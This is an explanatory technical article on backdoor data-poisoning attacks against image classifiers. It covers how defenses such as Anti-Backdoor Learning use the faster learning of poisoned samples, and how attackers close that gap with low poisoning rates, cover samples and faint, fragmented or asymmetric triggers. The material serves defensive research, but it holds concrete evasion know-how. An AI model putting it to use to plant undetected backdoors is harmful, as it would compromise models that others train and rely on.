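# Backdoor attacks designed to erase the learning-speed gap

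## What is the learning-speed gap, and how do defenses use it?

A backdoor attack makes an image classifier give a label chosen by the attacker whenever a certain pattern appears in an input. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. In the most studied version, the attacker plants the backdoor by tampering with the training data. Networks usually fit the attacker's samples sooner than the rest, and one family of defenses uses this learning-speed gap to find them.

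Most of the measurements here use CIFAR-10, a small benchmark whose training set has 50,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Suppose an attacker takes 5,000 of these images, stamps a small checkered patch in the corner of each, and relabels them all as "cat". The patch is the trigger, "cat" is the target label, and each altered image is a poisoned sample. A network trained on this set learns to tell ships from frogs, but it also learns to classify images with the patch as cats. This is roughly how BadNets works, a 2017 attack that is still used as a baseline. A clean-label attack teaches the network the same association without changing any labels, because the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already show cats.

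The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, 10% in the example. It excludes cover samples, which some later attacks add and which carry the trigger but keep their correct label. Attacks can succeed at much lower rates. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren et al., 2021), four of six attacks reached nearly 100% success on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.5%, or 250 images.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from classes other than the target that the model assigns to the target label. The ASR formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead covers the whole test set, including the target class, so a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% on a test set of ten equally sized classes. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model classifies correctly. A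 successful attack leaves clean accuracy roughly unchanged.

The learning-speed gap is the difference between the losses of poisoned and clean samples early in training. Classifiers are usually trained to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a single sample equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the sample's label in the training set. A ten-class network that spreads its probability evenly has p = 0.1 and a loss of about 2.3. The loss is 0.5 at p = 0.61 and approaches zero as p approaches 1. On a poisoned sample, the label is the attacker's, so a low loss means that the network has learned the backdoor.

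A data-only attacker can change the training set and nothing else. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this attacker from one who can also change the training procedure and objective. Speed-based defenses assume a data-only attacker, since the defender has to run the training to watch the losses. The distinction also affects how to read benchmark tables. WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, was built for an attacker who controls training. Huang and colleagues used only its trigger, and they had to strengthen the warp before it worked as plain data poisoning.

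### Why the poison usually comes first

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean samples. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones over the first few epochs (passes through the training set), and in six it was close to zero after two epochs. The exceptions were SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays a wave pattern, and two attacks that work on the network's internal features. Attacks with higher attack success rates (ASR) showed faster drops.

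To classify cats, a network must find what thousands of different photographs have in common. To learn the backdoor, it only has to map the trigger to the target label, as *DLP* (2024) observes. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, suggests that the backdoor is learned faster probably because its weight updates are concentrated in one direction. In a batch of 100 images from the example, about ten carry the patch, and all ten push the weights towards the same label, while the clean images push towards ten different ones. Networks may also learn only the simplest part of a trigger. When Huang and colleagues took eight attacks whose triggers cover the entire image and cut the training triggers to about 40% of the image, ASR fell only slightly.

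Li and colleagues concluded from this that fast learning is a built-in weakness of backdoors. They argued that a trigger has to be easy to learn, or else the attack loses its effect or needs far more poison. The *BackdoorBench* measurements support part of that claim, since the poison's loss fell faster with higher poisoning rates and stronger triggers. But in some of its BadNets runs, the poison's loss fell more slowly than the clean loss and the attack still ended with a high ASR, so a backdoor can evidently work without being learned quickly. The general pattern has held up well enough for *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) to build a new defense on it, although some clean samples end training at losses as low as the poison's.

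### Anti-Backdoor Learning, step by step

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a method by Li and colleagues, widens the gap before using it. They give two reasons why simply training for about five epochs and discarding the samples with the lowest loss fails. First, poisoned samples lose their high loss quickly on average, but some keep it and so stay in the training set. Certain triggers work with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned samples, so the remaining ones can be enough to implant the backdoor. Second, waiting longer before discarding samples does not help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have low losses too.

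For the first 20 of 100 epochs ABL replaces the usual loss ℓ of each sample with what they call the local gradient ascent loss:

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

Li and colleagues set the threshold γ to 0.5 in their experiments. While a sample's loss is above 0.5, the sign is +1 and training proceeds normally. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips, and minimizing −ℓ pushes the loss back up. The loss of clean samples ends up hovering near the threshold, while the loss of poisoned samples falls well below it. Li and colleagues attribute this simply to how fast the poisoned samples' loss falls. The shape of cross-entropy probably also contributes. Its gradient with respect to the score of the written label has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label. This is 0.39 at the threshold but only 0.05 once p reaches 0.95, so a sample whose loss falls far enough below the threshold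 is pushed back up only weakly.

Setting γ to zero turns the formula back into ordinary training. Against BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, the 1% of samples with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training were 26% poison on CIFAR-10, where a random draw would give 10%. The figure was 21% on a subset of ImageNet, a larger photo collection, and 89% on the traffic signs of GTSRB. With γ at 0.5, it was 100% on all three. So by epoch 20, ordinary training had left rather little of the natural gap on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, and ABL was using a gap that its own loss function had maintained.

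ABL then isolates suspected poisons by ranking the 50,000 samples by loss and setting aside the lowest 1%, which is 500 images. The example has 5,000 poisons, so even a flawless isolation leaves 4,500 of them in the remaining 49,500 images. Deleting the 500 and retraining from scratch would not remove the backdoor. When Li and colleagues tried this against BadNets, the ASR stayed at 100%.

ABL instead trains for another 60 epochs on the full dataset, backdoor and all, to recover clean accuracy. In the last 20 epochs it unlearns the backdoor by minimizing

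(average loss on the remaining samples) − (average loss on the isolated samples)

Because of the minus sign, training moves the network away from the target label on the 500 isolated images. All 5,000 poisons share one trigger and one label, so breaking the link on these 500 largely breaks it for the rest, even though the other 4,500 still train the network toward the target label. ABL can therefore work even if it misses nine poisons in ten, but it fails if the isolated set is mostly clean images, because the last stage then damages the network's ordinary knowledge and leaves the backdoor in place.

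Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the ASR from 100% to 3.04%. Clean accuracy was 86.11%, compared with 85.43% for the same network without any defense and 89.12% when it was trained only on clean data. Across ten attacks, ABL lowered the average ASR from 97.73% to 7.69%, though the Composite Backdoor Attack still succeeded 29.81% of the time. When half the training set was poisoned, isolating 1% of it still reduced the ASR of BadNets to 4.98%. When 70% was poisoned, ABL worked only against BadNets, and the other three attacks tested had ASRs of 29% to 69%.

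These results date from 2021, and all ten attacks predate the defense, so their designers had no reason to hide how quickly a model learns the poisoned examples. An attack that kept the loss on those examples high would defeat the isolation step. It was then an open question whether anyone could build such an attack without controlling the training, but attackers who control only the data have since found ways to do it.

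### Later defenses on the same signal

Several defenses over the next few years kept the assumption but used it differently. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, introduced PIPD, which reuses ABL's loss but treats its ranking as a first guess. PIPD presumes that the 1% of samples with the lowest loss are poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss are clean. It finds the internal feature channels on which the two groups differ most, then uses those channels to re-sort the whole training set over eight rounds. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.95% of the poisoned samples on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones, compared with 90.64% and 1.07% for ABL.

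ASD, the method of *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023), starts from ten trusted images per class and gradually sorts the data into a clean pool, which keeps its labels, and a polluted pool, which ASD trains on without labels. The last stage uses learning speed to recover clean images that are hard to learn. ASD trains a temporary copy of the model on all the data for one epoch, then moves the samples whose loss fell least into the clean pool.

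*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced loss with entropy, a measure of how uncertain a network's prediction is. After one epoch, entropy tends to be low on poisoned images and high on clean ones. The method keeps training a "Victim" network on the low-entropy samples, which makes it better at detecting poison, and trains the "Beneficiary", the network intended for use, on the others.

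CBD trains two networks instead of using isolation. According to *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), it stops training the first network early, when that network has captured mainly the backdoor, and then trains the second to share as little information as possible with the first. If the first network has learned clean features instead, the second learns to avoid those features.

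### Measuring the gap

The average curves that Li and colleagues plotted show a gap between poisoned and clean samples, but they don't show how much the two groups overlap. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) proposed measuring speed by the slope of the poison's loss curve, which describes only the poison. A defender has to pick out individual samples, so it is more useful to compare the distribution of losses for all poisoned samples with the distribution for all clean ones after a set number of epochs. Researchers can make this comparison because they know which samples they poisoned.

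The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the comparison as the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample has a lower loss than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. At an AUC of 1, every poisoned sample has a lower loss than every clean sample. At 0.5, ranking samples by loss separates them no better than chance. Below 0.5, the network is fitting clean samples first, and a defender who isolates the samples with the lowest losses will tend to collect clean data.

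Huang and colleagues computed this for twelve attacks at a 5% poisoning rate, scoring each sample by its average training loss over the first 20 epochs. The values below are for CIFAR-10, averaged over the networks they tested.

| Attack | Trigger | AUC of early loss |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | Wave pattern over the whole image, clean-label | 0.974 |
| CL | Patch plus adversarial noise, clean-label | 0.909 |
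| Blend | A second picture blended in | 0.882 |
| BadNets | Small patch | 0.856 |
| Nashville | Instagram-style colour filter | 0.761 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 0.567 |

The gap varies considerably even among attacks that were not designed to close it. WaNet's poisoned samples were barely distinguishable from clean ones by loss. The dataset also matters, since the AUC for BadNets dropped to 0.678 on GTSRB. SIG shows the risk of mixing measures, because its average loss fell more slowly than that of most attacks in the 2021 curves, yet it has the highest AUC in the table. The two experiments used different networks and poisoning rates, which may explain the difference, but the loss on poisoned samples can also fall slowly and still stay below the loss on clean samples throughout.

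AUC can be a misleading measure of how well ABL isolates poisons, because it covers the whole loss ranking and ABL uses only the bottom 1%. In the earlier example of 5,000 poisons and 45,000 clean images, if 450 unusually easy clean images had losses below every poison and all other clean images had losses above every poison, the AUC would be 0.99, but only 50 of the 500 isolated samples would be poisons. Conversely, if 500 poisons had the lowest losses and the other 4,500 were distributed like clean data, the AUC would be only 0.55, but all 500 isolated samples would be poisons.

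WaNet may be an intermediate case. In tests by Chen and colleagues, ABL reduced its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.10% to 2.23%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.67% to 84.15%. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* reports nearly the same pair of numbers for ABL and attributes the lost accuracy to clean images in the isolated set. These results are only loosely comparable with the AUC of 0.567 because the experiments used different setups. Still, they show that a low AUC alone does not prove that an attack evades isolation. Proving that requires either the share of poisoned samples in the isolated set or the ASR after the defense has run.

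Papers use different settings even for the same defense. Guo and colleagues ran ABL with 10 epochs before isolation instead of 20, and isolated 5% of the data instead of 1%. Against a plain patch at a 5% poisoning rate, ABL with these settings caught 95% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean ones. That result is a fair baseline for judging attacks that try to slow the learning down.

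## What must an attack change to close the gap?

An attacker can evade ABL by poisoning fewer images, without redesigning the trigger. When Guo and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate of the plain patch from 5% to 0.3%, or about 150 CIFAR-10 images, the share of the poison that ABL caught dropped from 95% to 2%. ABL isolated the 5% of images with the lowest loss, so a random draw of the same size would have caught more. Without a defense, the patch still reached an ASR of 99%.

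Whether a network learns the trigger before the clean data depends on four quantities: the poisoning rate, the strength of the trigger in each sample, how consistently the trigger predicts the target label, and how fast the network learns the clean data.

### The four quantities

A trigger's strength depends partly on its size and visibility. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, classifiers learned the backdoor faster when the patch was twice as wide or the trigger was more visible. Speed here means how quickly the loss on triggered test images falls as the poison's weight in the training objective rises from zero to full, rather than over epochs.

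A trigger's strength also depends on the clean data. According to *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), a trigger of a given magnitude works best in the direction where the density of clean data falls off most steeply. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, reach a similar result for linear classifiers, where the best direction is the one in which clean images vary least. Seddik and Seddik (2026) state the opposite in the discussion section of *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, but their formula divides the trigger's size by the spread of the clean data along the trigger's direction, which agrees with the other two papers. A faint pattern can therefore be a strong trigger if ordinary photographs rarely vary in that way.

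The number of poisoned samples matters because each one pushes the model towards the target label. But Guo and colleagues consider a lower poisoning rate or a smaller trigger an unreliable way to weaken a backdoor, because finding a value that works takes trial and error. They consider cover samples more reliable.

Cover samples change the third quantity, consistency, because the trigger alone no longer determines the label. Consistency also changes when one trigger leads to several target classes depending on what the image shows, which *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls target mapping. *TED-LaST* also describes showing the network only part of the trigger in training and all of it at test time, which instead lowers the trigger's strength. An attacker can combine these methods and apply them to many kinds of trigger.

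A data-only attacker has the least control over how fast the network learns the clean data, since that depends largely on the dataset and on the network and training settings the defender chooses. *Backdoor Learning Curves* found that simple classifiers with strong regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small, could learn the clean task well but largely fail to learn the backdoor.

### A toy model with one weight

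The following model is an illustration, not a published result. It has ten classes and a single trainable weight w. A logit is the raw score for a class before the network turns its scores into probabilities. A trigger of strength s gives the target class a logit of ws, and all other logits stay at zero. The probability of the target label on a triggered sample is then

p = e^(ws) / (e^(ws) + 9)

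At the start w is 0, so p is 0.1. The loss on a poisoned sample has a gradient of size 1 − p with respect to the logit, and therefore of size s(1 − p) with respect to w. If poisoned samples make up a share r of the training set and the learning rate is η, each step of training on the average loss raises w by ηrs(1 − p). The logit then rises by s times that amount:

growth of the logit per step = η r s² (1 − p)

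A stronger trigger speeds up learning in two ways. It makes each update to the weight larger, and it makes each unit of weight add more to the logit. Halving the trigger's strength therefore slows the logit's early growth fourfold, while halving the number of poisons slows it only twofold. If the steps are small, the rest of the loss curve stretches by the same factor. A poison whose loss falls to 0.5 after one epoch at full strength would need four epochs at half strength and sixteen at quarter strength, which is close to the 20 epochs after which ABL isolates samples.

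Whether the network learns the trigger first also depends on the clean data. Suppose the images of each class share one feature of strength c, which feeds the logit of that class in the same way. With ten equal classes, each class makes up about a tenth of the training set, so its logit initially grows in proportion to 0.1c². At a poisoning rate of 10%, the network learns the trigger first if s is larger than c. At 0.3%, s must be almost six times c. Real classes have no single shared feature, but this effect may partly explain why a patch that stood out at 5% did not stand out at 0.3%.

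### Adding cover samples

Now let the training set contain n_p poisoned samples and n_c cover samples. Each poison pushes the target logit up with a force of 1 − p, and each cover pushes it down with a force of p, because any probability on the target label is an error there. The two forces cancel when n_p(1 − p) = n_c p, so the fitted probability settles at

p = n_p / (n_p + n_c)

With equal numbers of covers and poisons, p settles at 0.5. The logit is then ln 9, or about 2.2, and the loss on the poison stays near 0.69. ABL holds the clean samples around its loss threshold of 0.5, so the poison stays above them and never reaches the bottom of the ranking. In this model, 65 covers for every 100 poisons would be enough to keep the loss just above 0.5.

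Covers barely affect the beginning of training. When p is 0.1, 100 poisons push the logit up with a total force of 90 and 100 covers push it down with a force of 10, so it grows 11% more slowly than without covers. The covers push harder as the network learns the trigger. They therefore stop the fall in loss partway, however long training lasts, whereas a weaker trigger only delays the fall, and longer training makes up for the delay.

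The attacker can recover the lost effect with an asymmetric trigger, which is stronger at test time than in training. After training with equal numbers of poisons and covers, the weight is (ln 9)/s. Doubling the trigger to 2s at test time raises the logit from ln 9 to 2 ln 9. Since e^(2 ln 9) is 81, the target label's probability rises from 0.5 to 81/(81 + 9), or 0.9.

Flynn and colleagues provide some support for training with a weaker trigger, although they measured attack success, not learning speed. They kept the test trigger fixed and varied the strength of the training trigger. In linear classifiers, attack success rose with training strength up to a point and then declined. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned samples so easy to classify that a small weight on the trigger is enough, and increasing that weight would barely reduce the loss. A ResNet-18 trained to separate two CIFAR-10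 classes showed the same pattern with a 5% poisoning rate and a 2×2-pixel patch.

The toy model reproduces this pattern if training stops after a fixed number of steps. By then, a very weak trigger has hardly changed w, and a very strong one has reached a low loss with a small w, so w is largest at some trigger strength in between.

### What the toy leaves out

The toy model has no image content. When p is 0.5, the other nine classes each get a probability of only 0.056, so the model would predict the target label every time even without the stronger test trigger. The model therefore can't predict ASR, and the 0.9 above is a probability, not a success rate. In a real network, a picture of a ship raises the logit for "ship". If half of the triggered ships in the training set are labeled "cat" and the other half keep the label "ship", a network that relies on both the trigger and the ship's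 appearance will give the two labels roughly equal probability. A stronger trigger at test time can then make "cat" the more likely label.

Image content also matters for clean-label attacks, where every poisoned image already shows a cat. Once the network recognizes cats, p is high on these images with or without the trigger, so training does little more to strengthen the trigger's weight. The toy model cannot predict how quickly the loss falls for these attacks, or whether a low loss means that the network has learned the trigger.

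The toy also treats training time and the amount of poison as interchangeable, which they are not in practice. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, a pretrained ResNet-18 misclassified 88% of triggered images as the attacker intended after 10 epochs of further training with 15% poison. With 5% poison it reached only 53% after 50 epochs, though the toy predicts that the second network would be further along in learning the backdoor. The attack relabelled each poisoned image as the next class in the list instead of as a single target class, so the network had to use the image as well as the trigger.

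The toy model also omits nonlinear features. It keeps s fixed, but a real network adjusts its internal features during training and can become more sensitive to the trigger. Seddik and Seddik analyze a two-class model with and without one adjustable nonlinear feature. The trigger's effect on the trained model grows with the poisoning rate times the square of the trigger's strength without that feature, and with the rate times the fourth power of the strength when the feature is included. To keep the same ASR after halving the trigger's strength, an attacker would therefore need four times as many poisons without the feature and sixteen times as many with it. On three image datasets, they also found that a weaker trigger was enough when networks could learn features than when the same networks had frozen features, at every poisoning rate they tried.

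Their formulas describe where training ends up, not how long it takes, so they do not show that halving a trigger slows learning sixteenfold. They suggest that the toy model's square law depends on its fixed features and may not carry over to a deep network. A model with one weight also cannot predict whether a network that has only seen pieces of a trigger will respond to the complete pattern, or whether doubling a trigger in the pixels doubles its effect on the logit.

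The toy model's third omission is memorization. A large network can memorize the labels of individual images, including the wrong labels on poisoned ones. The loss on the poisoned images can then fall below 0.69 even though the covers keep the trigger's weight from growing. The toy model therefore cannot predict how long the loss stays level, and it assigns every poisoned image the same loss, although real ones differ. ABL could still isolate a few poisoned images that the network memorizes early.

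### Three meanings of a closed gap

Papers often say an attack breaks the assumption behind speed-based defenses without saying which of three aims it has achieved. One aim is to lower the AUC to 0.5, the level of chance. An attack that does this can still leave enough poisoned examples at the bottom of the ranking for ABL to isolate. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) reports AUCs for ABL and other detection methods.

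A more ambitious attack pushes the AUC below 0.5, so that the network fits clean samples first. This misleads isolation and can also undermine PIPD's assumption that the samples with the highest loss are clean. But an attack that goes too far creates the opposite gap, and a defender who suspects this can look for the samples that the network learns late. Guo and colleagues built part of their defense on this reversed order.

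The easiest goal for an attack is to keep its poisoned images out of the few percent of training images with the lowest losses. Suppose a training set has 5,000 poisoned images and 45,000 clean ones, and the poisoned images' losses are spread evenly between the 5th and 50th percentiles of the clean losses. The AUC is 0.725, so the network still tends to learn the poisoned images earlier. But ABL isolates only the 500 images with the lowest losses, and these are all clean because 2,250 clean images have lower losses than any poisoned image.

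A defense that examines more of the ranking would detect the same attack. HARVEY, the defense in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, begins with the half of the training set that has the lowest loss. Its loss function is different but ranks the samples in the same order. In the example, that half would contain about 4,500 of the 5,000 poisons, raising the share of poison from 10% to 18%. HARVEY then trains further models on the suspicious samples to increase that share each round, so a modest initial increase may be enough.

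Isolation measurements can show that an attack achieved the third aim, but not the other two. Guo and colleagues also tested ABL against Adap-Blend, an attack that combines cover samples with an asymmetric trigger. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the training set held 2,500 poisons. ABL isolated the 5% of samples with the lowest loss, and a random 5% would have contained about 125 poisons. ABL's detection rate was 0.00 to two decimal places, so it caught at most a dozen. The attack clearly kept its poison out of the bottom of the loss ranking, but the detection rate doesn't show where in the other 95% the poison was. It could have been just above the cut, where HARVEY's first split would still catch it, or near the top, where a defender would have to search for high losses instead.

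## Do weaker, partial or randomized triggers slow learning?

Published loss curves show that poisoning fewer images slows the learning of the backdoor. The evidence is thinner for triggers that are faint, incomplete or different in every image, and much of it comes from attacks that also use cover samples. Attackers developed most of these triggers for purposes other than slowing learning, such as evading human inspectors or defenses that look for clusters inside the network.

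### Faint triggers and fragments

The simplest way to weaken a trigger is to make it more transparent. The Blend attack mixes a second picture into the image, so each pixel becomes

(1 − α) × original + α × trigger

where α is the opacity. A lower α makes the trigger's contribution smaller, and in the toy model half the strength means a quarter of the speed. It also leaves more of the original picture in place. A triggered ship then still looks very much like a ship, and the network has to override more evidence to fit the label "cat".

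An attacker can also split the trigger into pieces and put only some of them in each poisoned image. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mo and colleagues divided a trigger the size of the whole image into 16 segments and put a random eight in each poisoned sample. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight segments from 16, so few of the 500 poisoned samples in a 1% attack would carry the same combination, although any two would share four segments on average. At test time the attacker uses all 16 segments.

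In a simple model, giving each poison a random half of the trigger slows learning more than giving every poison the same half. Suppose the network has a separate weight for each of the 16 segments and all segments are equally strong. When every poison carries the full trigger, each one increases all 16 weights, and its score for the target label depends on all 16. With random halves, each weight grows half as fast and each poison's score depends on only eight weights, so the score on the training samples rises a quarter as fast. If every poison carried the same eight segments, those eight weights would grow at the full rate, and the score would rise half as fast as with the full trigger.

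Training with random halves of the trigger also helps the attacker more at test time than training with a fixed half. The complete trigger then uses 16 trained weights instead of eight, which doubles the score. With a fixed half, the segments left out would add nothing because they never appeared in training.

Real networks may not treat the segments separately. Huang and colleagues found that cropped triggers worked almost as well as whole ones. But they measured attack success rate rather than learning speed, and a network could learn a fragment more slowly and still reach the same success rate.

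A related method uses several small patches and stamps one of them on each poisoned image. With four patches, each appears on a quarter of the poisoned images, so at a 5% poisoning rate each patch appears in only 1.25% of the training set. The attack gets the full slowdown only if the network learns each patch independently. If the network learns a feature the patches share, such as a sharp-edged square that photographs rarely contain, using several patches slows learning little.

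### "Slow release"

Mo and colleagues group these methods under the name "slow release" and describe them with one formula. Each poisoned sample is a pair

(x ⊕ I(δ, β), target label), with β drawn from R_t, a subset of R

Here x is the original image, δ is the trigger pattern, and ⊕ means adding the trigger to the image. The setting β can be the pattern's opacity or a geometric property such as its size, spacing or location, and I(δ, β) is the pattern with that setting applied. R contains all possible settings, and R_t contains the weaker ones that the attacker uses in training. At test time, a function g converts each training setting into its full-strength counterpart. For example, the attacker might train with two patches of a four-patch trigger and test with all four.

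Under this definition, the attacker prepares every poisoned sample before training starts. The network trains on the same weak triggers in every epoch, although the name suggests a schedule. Mo and colleagues also mention poisoning the model gradually during training, but that would normally require some control over when the network trains on each sample, which a data-only attacker lacks.

The idea also predates ABL and did not begin as a way to slow learning. Mo and colleagues trace it to two 2020 papers, one by Xie and colleagues on attacking federated learning, in which many participants train one model together, and one by Xue and colleagues. The asymmetric trigger is older still. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, credit it to the 2017 paper by Xinyun Chen and colleagues that introduced Blend. Chen and colleagues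 made the training trigger faint so that people inspecting the dataset would overlook it, and found that the standard trigger still gave a high ASR at test time.

### Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch

Qi and colleagues combined weak and varied triggers in two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, to defeat a different family of defenses, which includes Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures. A trained network represents each image as a list of feature values. Among the samples labelled "cat", the features of the real cats and the poisoned images usually form two separate clusters. These defenses try to find the poisoned cluster and delete it.

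Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the clusters. A backdoored network may develop an internal signal for the trigger that outweighs everything else in the image. It may also learn the backdoor as a separate shortcut that doesn't use the image's content, so it need not represent poisoned and clean cats alike. Their main remedy for both was to add cover samples.

The weak training triggers were introduced largely to offset the drop in attack success rate caused by cover samples. The triggers are varied to scatter the poisoned samples across the feature space so that they don't form a tight cluster.

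Adap-Blend cuts a full-size picture into segments and blends a random selection of them into each training image at low opacity. At test time it uses the whole picture at a higher opacity. Adap-Patch puts one of several small patches on each training image and combines fully opaque patches at test time.

Any effect on learning speed is therefore a by-product. Such an effect is plausible, because a trigger signal that dominates the network's features would also quickly lower the loss on poisoned images. But clustering and speed are separate properties, since a network could learn poisoned images early and still cluster them with the real cats, or learn them late and cluster them separately. ABL failed to detect Adap-Blend in the tests by Guo and colleagues, but this failure cannot be attributed to the trigger alone because the attack also included cover samples.

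### Triggers that change with the image

In a sample-specific attack, the trigger's pixels differ from image to image. WaNet warps each image slightly, so the change depends on what the image shows. Input-Aware, which Li and colleagues call Dynamic, uses a second network to generate a pattern for each image. Neither attack gives the classifier a fixed patch to memorize, so it has to learn what the altered images have in common, which should take longer.

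Classifiers apparently learn the Input-Aware trigger quickly. When Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with this attack, the average loss on the poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs, as it was for BadNets. One possible reason is that a single generator, which the attack's designers had already trained, produced all the patterns. The patterns may share features that a classifier picks up easily, even though they differ from image to image.

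ABL still removed this backdoor less completely than the BadNets one, leaving an ASR of 18.46% compared with about 3%. The loss fell early for both attacks, so slow learning does not explain the difference. Perhaps unlearning the trigger on 500 isolated images carries over less well to other images when each image has its own trigger pattern.

WaNet's AUC, by contrast, was close to chance even though Huang and colleagues left out the original attack's cover samples, so the warp itself seems to be hard to learn early. But WaNet is also a weak trigger. When Guo and colleagues trained on 5% WaNet poison without any defense, the ASR was 65%, compared with 100% for a plain patch. Models may learn the warp slowly because it is faint, not because it varies between images.

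Blend uses a trigger that is faint but the same in every image. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Blend's loss also came close to zero within two epochs, so a trigger that is hard for people to see is not necessarily hard for a network to learn.

### What happens with only 150 poisoned images

Li and colleagues ran BadNets on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the loss on the poisoned examples fell faster at each higher rate.

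In tests published in September 2025, Guo and colleagues poisoned as little as 0.3% of the training data. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with either 2,500 or 150 poisoned images. Two of their main attacks used no cover samples. One was a plain 6×6-pixel patch in the corner, and the other was Freq, a clean-label attack that adds a high-frequency pattern. Each pair in the table gives the share of poisoned images that a defense caught, then the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

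| Defense | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | Freq, 5% | Freq, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95% / 1% | 2% / 5% | 93% / 1% | 1% / 5% |
| PIPD | 95% / 0% | 0% / 2% | 91% / 0% | 0% / 2% |
| ASD | 100% / 47% | 12% / 50% | 91% / 49% | 62% / 49% |
| Victim and Beneficiary | 100% / 19% | 65% / 36% | 100% / 41% | 100% / 48% |

ABL isolated 2,500 images in each test. At the lower poisoning rate, these included about three of the 150 patched images, while a random 2,500 would include seven or eight on average. A random draw would include three or fewer about 5% of the time, so chance could explain the patch result. But ABL also isolated only one or two of the 150 Freq images, and a random draw would do that badly less than 2% of the time.

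Yet in both cases the AUC stayed above 0.5, although it was lower than at the 5% rate.

A detection rate below chance and an AUC above 0.5 can occur together because clean images vary widely in difficulty. After 10 epochs, a network fits its easiest photographs almost perfectly but still gets the hardest ones wrong. ABL isolates only the 2,500 images with the lowest losses, and at least that many of the 49,850 clean images can easily have losses near zero. The patched images all depend on the same partly learned trigger, so their losses probably lie closer together, below the middle of the clean range but above the bottom.

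Suppose three of the 150 poisoned samples fall in the lowest 5% of the clean losses and the other 147 spread evenly between the 5th and 75th percentiles. The AUC is then about 0.61, and ABL still misses 98% of the poisoned samples.

The results for the Victim and Beneficiary method fit this explanation. It also looks for samples that the network learns early, but it flags far more samples than ABL does. At the 0.3% rate, it caught 65% of the patched images while flagging 36% of the clean ones, and it caught all of the Freq images while flagging 48% of the clean ones. Most of the poisoned images were probably still in the half of the data that the network learned faster.

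The patch result for ASD also supports this. ASD mostly treats low-loss images as clean, and it flagged only 12% of the patched images, compared with 50% of the clean ones. The Freq result fits less well, since ASD flagged 62% of the Freq-poisoned images.

A very low poisoning rate also causes a problem for ABL that is unrelated to learning speed. Even if the 150 poisons had produced the lowest losses in the training set, they would have made up only 6% of the isolated images, and ABL would also have unlearned 2,350 clean images in its last stage. With the original isolation share of 1%, at most 30% of the isolated images could have been poisons.

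### Conflicting results at low poisoning rates

The way Guo and colleagues ran ABL may have contributed to its collapse. They used a shorter first stage and a larger isolated set, and they don't mention the local gradient ascent loss, which ABL uses to hold clean images near a loss of 0.5. They took their settings from the official code, so they may have used this loss without mentioning it. If they didn't use it, more easy clean images would have reached the bottom of the ranking.

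With its original settings, ABL worked well at a 1% poisoning rate, where all 500 images it isolates could in principle be poisoned. Li and colleagues found that it cut the ASR from 99.52% to 3.01% for BadNets and from 99.48% to 8.58% for Blend. Evidently, a 1% poisoning rate slows learning but still lets ABL find the poisoned images.

He, Xu and colleagues (2023) used an even lower poisoning rate in *Confidence-Driven Sampling for Backdoor Attacks*. Their paper is mainly about which images an attacker should poison, but it includes a baseline that poisons a random 0.2% of CIFAR-10, or 100 images. They trained a ResNet-18, ran the defenses with default settings, and averaged the results over five runs.

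| Attack | ASR without defense | ASR after ABL |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 16.8% |
| Blend | 89.7% | 57.2% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 5.2% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 4.5% |

ABL did worse against BadNets and Blend here than it had at 1%, as would be expected from either slower learning or a more diluted isolated set. But it still removed most of the BadNets backdoor with even less poison than Guo and colleagues used, so a low poisoning rate doesn't always defeat it.

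The results for Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, the two attacks with weakened triggers, are harder to explain. They should have been the best hidden of the four, yet ABL suppressed them most. This depends partly on the network. When He and colleagues trained a VGG16 instead, the ASR of Adap-Blend after ABL was 25.4%, higher than the 14.2% for BadNets but still well below the 55.1% for Blend. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that ABL caught almost none of Adap-Blend's poisoned samples at either poisoning rate and failed to stop the attack.

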